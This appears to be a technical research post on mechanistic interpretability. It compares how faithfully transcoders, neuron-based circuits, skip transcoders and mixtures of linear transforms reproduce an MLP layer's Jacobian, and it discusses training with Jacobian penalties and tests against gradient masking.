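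For input misattribution, this disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a transcoder with the wrong derivative wrongly predicts the effect of some change to its input. All the incorrect encoders in the two-direction example give the wrong output when attention is removed, so they also fail the predictive standard if removing attention counts as a new input. Applying that standard in practice therefore requires deciding which new inputs to include.

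Someone who wants to edit or steer the model can't ignore the error, because removing a head or adding a vector separates the two signals by design. Someone who only wants to forecast the model's behaviour on ordinary text may be able to, since such text rarely separates them. Unusual prompts can also separate them. If a story moves Copenhagen to Sweden, attention may bring in a vector for Sweden while the city's name still points to Denmark. An MLP that looks up the country from the city would add Denmark, while one that amplifies what attention wrote would add Sweden. A transcoder that learned to read the wrong vector would predict the wrong country. Comparing the transcoder's outputs with the MLP's on many such prompts would test for this error and satisfy the predictive standard without altering the model's activations.

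## Responses to a poor match, including training on the Jacobian

A transcoder that matches its MLP badly can still be useful if researchers check its results against the real layer. They can also use the MLP's own neurons, train the transcoder differently, or replace it with another kind of layer. Each of these options takes more computation than the one before it or makes the resulting circuits harder to read, except that using neurons requires no training.

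### Keeping the transcoder and checking its edges

A single backward pass through the MLP gives the credit each source should get. If the transcoder assigns a source about the same share, a researcher can keep the edge. If it doesn't, they can drop the edge or replace its value with the MLP's credit, using the transcoder's features only to label the layer's output. This method needs no training and works with any public transcoder.

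The check has to cover every source, including those with no edge in the graph. In the two-input example, the substitute ignores $x_2$, so a check limited to existing edges would show that $x_1$ gets too much credit but not that the excess belongs to $x_2$.

Filtering out whole features is a cruder response. Keeping only the neuron features would remove about three quarters of the most influential early-layer nodes in Gemma 3 4B's graphs and 40% of the most influential late-layer ones. It would also remove sensible combinations of neurons, such as the two features for "red". The error nodes would have to absorb the removed features' contributions, so the graph would explain less of the model's output.

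### Using the model's own neurons

A neuron's activation depends on its input through the MLP's own weights, so its gradient is correct by construction. The edges between neurons still depend on a rule for dividing credit, and the half rule that Arora and colleagues use does not give a neuron's true response to a small change in its input.

Neuron circuits had a reputation for needing too many nodes. Arora and colleagues trace much of this to earlier comparisons that used the coordinates of the MLP's output. When they used the activations before $W_{\text{down}}$ instead, circuits for subject-verb agreement became about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap between neuron circuits and sparse autoencoder circuits by replacing integrated gradients, which averages derivatives over several steps, with RelP, a single-pass method that freezes the nonlinearities and also applies the half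 rule. They didn't compare neurons with transcoders, so transcoder circuits may still be smaller.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", and scaling the activations of any group but one changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases, which is good evidence that individual neurons can have a clear role. But their account leaves out the other 234 neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more edges than neurons, and in the agreement task they needed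 about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb.

The number of neurons may also grow with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Gemma 3 27B needed roughly 290,000 neurons per token across its 62 layers. A circuit for one behaviour needs far fewer, since it doesn't have to preserve the model's predictions on every kind of text.

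Another possible drawback is that a neuron may have several meanings. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. The neuron is easy to label by its output but hard to label by its input, so a researcher studying input dependence would have to examine what activates it on each prompt.

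Shabalin and Piotrowski tested readability by giving a language model ten texts that activate each of two units, then asking which unit another text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. The Gemma Scope transcoders also left less of the influence on the output in error nodes than the same number of neurons did, though the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not. Neurons are the better choice when the inputs to a computation matter most, but a transcoder may still give a more compact description.

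### Starting the transcoder from neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski tried to get closer to both advantages by starting transcoder features at neuron directions. They set each encoder vector to one of a random neuron's two input directions, with 10% noise, set the decoder vectors to zero, and trained as usual. Layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 such directions, so in a transcoder with 262,000 features, about 13 features start at each one.

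After training, 92% of encoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. For decoder vectors, the figures were 93% and 12%. The encoder result mostly shows that training didn't move the vectors far, since they started almost exactly at neuron directions. The decoder result is more informative because those vectors started at zero, so their match with neuron output directions came from training. The method also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer features permanently inactive.

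A cosine of 0.5 is still a loose match. The similarity between a feature's outer product and a neuron's is the product of the two cosines:

$$\cos\big(d_f e_f^{\top},\, d_n e_n^{\top}\big) = \cos(d_f, d_n)\,\cos(e_f, e_n)$$

where $d_n$ and $e_n$ are the neuron's output and input directions. With 0.5 on both sides, the contributions to the Jacobian have a similarity of only 0.25. About 69% of the features in the neuron-initialised transcoder still fell short of the study's definition of a neuron feature.

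The researchers also tried two stricter methods. One assigns each feature to a neuron and lets it activate only when that neuron is among the strongest. The other starts from neurons and adds a loss term that pulls each feature's encoder and decoder toward combinations of the same four neurons.

| TopK transcoder, layer 22 | Active features | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
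| Random start | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neuron start | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Features tied to neurons | 32 | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Pulled toward four neurons | 32 | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| Random start | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |

None of these methods raised alignment by more than 0.013, a figure the study reports without error bars. Doubling the number of active features raised alignment by 0.051. Neuron initialisation therefore greatly improves the resemblance between weights but hardly changes the Jacobian. Because the initialisation itself creates that resemblance, the count of neuron features can't serve as an independent test. The method is quick to try, since training one of these transcoders takes about three hours on a single GPU.

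### Adding the Jacobian to the loss

The training loss itself can include the derivatives. Olah proposed penalising the squared difference between the Jacobians:

$$L(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z(x)) + \mu\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{TC}}(x)\rVert_F^2$$

The coefficient $\mu$ sets the weight of the new term. Olah estimates the term with random probes $v$ instead of computing both Jacobians in full. For the transcoder, $J_{\text{TC}}\,v$ is the sum of $d_f\,(e_f\cdot v)$ over the active features. The penalty therefore adjusts the active features' encoder and decoder vectors. It gives no ordinary gradient to the biases, which affect the Jacobian only by changing which features are active.

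In the toy model with a repeated training point, the penalty removed the datapoint feature. But the features for that point's three coordinates remained slightly rotated, so each output still depended a little on the wrong inputs.

One likely reason is that a small rotation adds very little error. Suppose the three encoders are $(1, -0.1, -0.1)$ and its rearrangements, with the decoders unchanged. At the repeated point, the squared difference between the Jacobians is 0.06, or 2% of the squared norm of the correct Jacobian. But each activation falls from 1 to 0.8, which lowers an L1 penalty by 20%. For small rotations, the errors in the output and the Jacobian grow with the square of the angle, while the sparsity penalty falls in proportion to the angle. Some rotation therefore lowers the total loss at any finite $\mu$, unless the sparsity penalty is completely flat around the unrotated encoders.

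It isn't clear whether anyone has published a transcoder trained this way on a real language model. Olah mentions that colleagues had thought about how these ideas relate to real models, but he left that work out of the note. Farnik and colleagues trained with a Jacobian term on language models, but they used it to find sparse connections through the real MLP, not to make a substitute match the MLP. On a real model, a perfect match may be the wrong goal if part of the MLP's Jacobian is a by-product of superposition, as Olah suspects.

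### Earlier uses and the choice of probes

Matching derivatives as well as values goes back at least to Sobolev training, which Czarnecki and colleagues introduced in 2017. In 2018, Srinivas and Fleuret applied Jacobian matching to knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They linked the difference between the networks' Jacobians to small input noise, which suggests a way to match a transcoder's Jacobian to the MLP's without computing derivatives. This method adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the input and trains the transcoder to output $\text{MLP}(x + \varepsilon)$. Training it to output $\text{MLP}(x)$ instead would teach it to ignore the noise, which pushes its Jacobian toward zero.

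Random probes treat all input directions equally, and work on physics emulators suggests that this is wasteful. In *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained small networks to predict the next state of a chaotic system. Such a network takes its own predictions as input, so its errors carry over to later steps. They fine-tuned the networks to match the Jacobian of the exact solver, either along random directions or along the network's current error. The error-directed version did better in 28 of 35 runs with different random seeds. Its average error after a fixed number of steps was 14% lower for the smaller networks and 31% lower for the larger ones.

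Only the mismatch in the direction of the current error affects the next error. In a space with $D$ dimensions, a random probe has on average only $1/D$ of its squared length in any particular direction. For a transcoder with 2,560 inputs, that is 0.04%.

The contributions of attention heads and upstream features are the directions that matter for attribution, so they are natural probes for a transcoder. If several layers have transcoders, one could also use the error that the earlier ones introduce into the MLP's input, which is a closer parallel to the physics case. Including some random probes would be sensible, because a penalty on selected directions leaves the others unconstrained.

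The physics results also show that matching derivatives can make predictions less accurate. Among the smaller networks that amplified their errors noticeably more than the solver would, fine-tuning raised the one-step error by a median factor of 2.2, although the errors after many steps usually fell. When a small network already carried its errors forward about as the solver would, fine-tuning made the later errors worse by a factor of 1.7. The larger networks, with about 33,000 parameters, didn't generally lose one-step accuracy. All these networks are tiny compared with a transcoder, but the results are a good reason to measure the Jacobian mismatch before training on it and to report the change in FVU afterwards. Bangera and Gupta also found that adding noise to the inputs worked about as well as their error-directed method on the small networks. They kept the clean targets, though, which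 suits a model that should correct its own errors but not a transcoder, which should respond to the noise as the MLP does.

### Cheating with barely active features

A transcoder can lower the Jacobian penalty without learning the right computation. Olah describes how features could do this with large weights, which give them large derivatives, and very negative biases, which keep them barely active. Researchers in adversarial robustness call this kind of manipulation gradient masking.

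For example, let $s$ be the input's component along a feature's encoder direction, and suppose $s = 1$ on some token. Compare an ordinary feature with a cheating one whose decoder vector is equally long:

| | Ordinary: ReLU($s$) | Cheating: ReLU($10s - 9.99$) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0.01 |
| Derivative | 1 | 10 |
| L1 penalty | 1 | 0.01 |
| Tanh penalty, tanh(4 × activation) | 1.00 | 0.04 |
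| Penalty on the number of active features | 1 | 1 |
| Actual change if $s$ falls by 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

The cheating feature adds ten times as much to the Jacobian as the ordinary one but almost nothing to the output. When $s$ falls by 0.1, its derivative predicts a change of −1, but the real change is only −0.01 because the feature switches off almost immediately.

This only works when $s$ barely varies on the tokens used. At $s = 1.1$, the cheating feature's activation would be 1.01 and the output would be badly wrong. But the penalty is most needed in directions with little variation, because the outputs don't determine the derivative there, and those are also the directions in which it is easiest to cheat.

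Olah found that a tanh sparsity penalty helps significantly. With the constant of 4 in the table, which Shabalin and Piotrowski used for their JumpReLU transcoders, it still penalises the cheating feature 25 times less than the ordinary one, compared with 100 times less under L1. A penalty on the number of active features, or a TopK limit, treats the two features equally. Olah also suggests penalising $\lVert d_f\rVert\,\lVert e_f\rVert$ for each active feature, which would penalise the cheating feature ten times as much as the ordinary one. This could also discourage large derivatives that are correct, so the penalty's weight would need to be chosen carefully.

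### What to hold out

If the training loss includes the Jacobian difference, high Jacobian alignment is no longer independent evidence that the transcoder is faithful, because the transcoder was trained to produce it. Measuring alignment on held-out text would reveal overfitting to particular tokens, but an unfaithful feature could also pass that test.

Removing an attention head's output from both layers' inputs is a better test. Such a large change exposes cheating features because the derivative at the starting point no longer describes how the output changes. If the training probes include attention heads, the researcher should leave some heads out of training entirely and use them for the test.

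Tests that don't use the Jacobian are also valuable. One is to compare the two layers' outputs on unusual prompts, like the story that moves Copenhagen to Sweden. Another is to train a transcoder with the same recipe on an artificial layer whose mechanism is known. Anyone who uses these tests to choose $\mu$ needs separate tests for the final result, because repeated selection would make the original ones part of the training.

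### Skip transcoders

Changing the architecture can remove limits that no loss term can. A skip transcoder adds one fixed linear map to the usual features:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Paulo and colleagues trained both skip transcoders and ordinary transcoders on Pythia 160M, a small language model. With 32 active features, replacing the MLP with an ordinary transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, while a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. With 64, the increases were 1.46% and 0.59%. The two types had about equally interpretable features. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to reconstruct circuits better because their reconstruction error is lower, but they didn't test this, and a lower error doesn't ensure that a transcoder's input dependence matches the MLP's.

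The skip connection frees the Jacobian from the rank ceiling, but it contributes the same matrix on every token, whereas the MLP's Jacobian varies. The best fixed matrix $W$ for matching the Jacobian is its average over tokens, $\bar J$, because

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - W\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - \bar J\rVert_F^2 + \lVert \bar J - W\rVert_F^2$$

One could compute $\bar J$ from the MLP, use it as $W_{\text{skip}}$ and train the features on the rest of the MLP's output. The ratio $\lVert \bar J\rVert_F^2 / \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert_F^2$, which can be computed before training, measures how much of the Jacobian a fixed map can capture. Paulo and colleagues instead started $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and trained it on the outputs. They suggest comparing the learned map with an analytical approximation of the MLP, but leave this to future work.

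In an attribution graph, the skip connection creates a path through the layer that doesn't pass through any feature. A source's contribution $\delta_s$ affects a later node by $v^{\top}W_{\text{skip}}\,\delta_s$ along this path, where $v$ is the direction that the later node reads. This effect is easy to calculate, but no feature explains it, so if most of the credit takes this path, the graph explains little of the MLP's computation.

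### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A mixture of linear transforms replaces each feature's fixed output direction with a matrix. Lindsey and colleagues write it as

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

The encoder vector $e_t$ and bias $b_t$ determine whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly, and the low-rank matrix $U_tV_t$ determines what the transform does to the input. Training uses the MLP's outputs and a sparsity penalty on the product of each transform's activation and the Frobenius norm of its matrix.

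For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used $N$ transforms of rank 512, $2N$ of rank 256 and so on down to $16N$ of rank 32, and increased $N$ to make larger mixtures. The smallest mixtures had a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Part of this advantage comes from the comparison itself, because each active transform can do much more than an active feature.

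The mixture's Jacobian has two parts:

$$J(x) = \sum_t \Big[\phi(a_t)\,U_tV_t + \phi'(a_t)\,(U_tV_t\,x)\,e_t^{\top}\Big], \qquad a_t = e_t\cdot x - b_t$$

The first part grows with the transform's activation, so the derivative can vary in strength from token to token, as it does in a gated neuron. A gated MLP is a sum of this form, with $w_{\text{gate}}$ as the encoder vector and one rank-one matrix, $w_{\text{down}}\,w_{\text{up}}^{\top}$, for each neuron. If $\phi$ is ReLU and the biases are zero, $J(x)\,x$ is twice the mixture's output. A gated MLP approximately has this factor of two, but a transcoder without biases does not.

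This makes the mixture a more natural substitute for a gated MLP, and its higher measured Jacobian alignment is encouraging. But its training loss still includes only output error and sparsity, so its Jacobian remains poorly determined along input directions that barely vary in the data. A Jacobian penalty could help here too.

Mixtures also make graphs harder to read. Lindsey and colleagues could describe when many transforms were active (one responded to full stops, another to Spanish text), but had more trouble describing what the transforms did. A transform has no fixed output direction, so it can't serve as a node in the usual way. The researchers instead take nodes from another method, such as sparse autoencoders trained before and after the layer, and label each edge with the transforms that carried it. Some of these labels add little information. In one graph, a "France" feature activated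 a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, and many other edges ran through transforms for common words such as "is". The autoencoders also add reconstruction errors, and the reader has to interpret both the features and the transforms between them.
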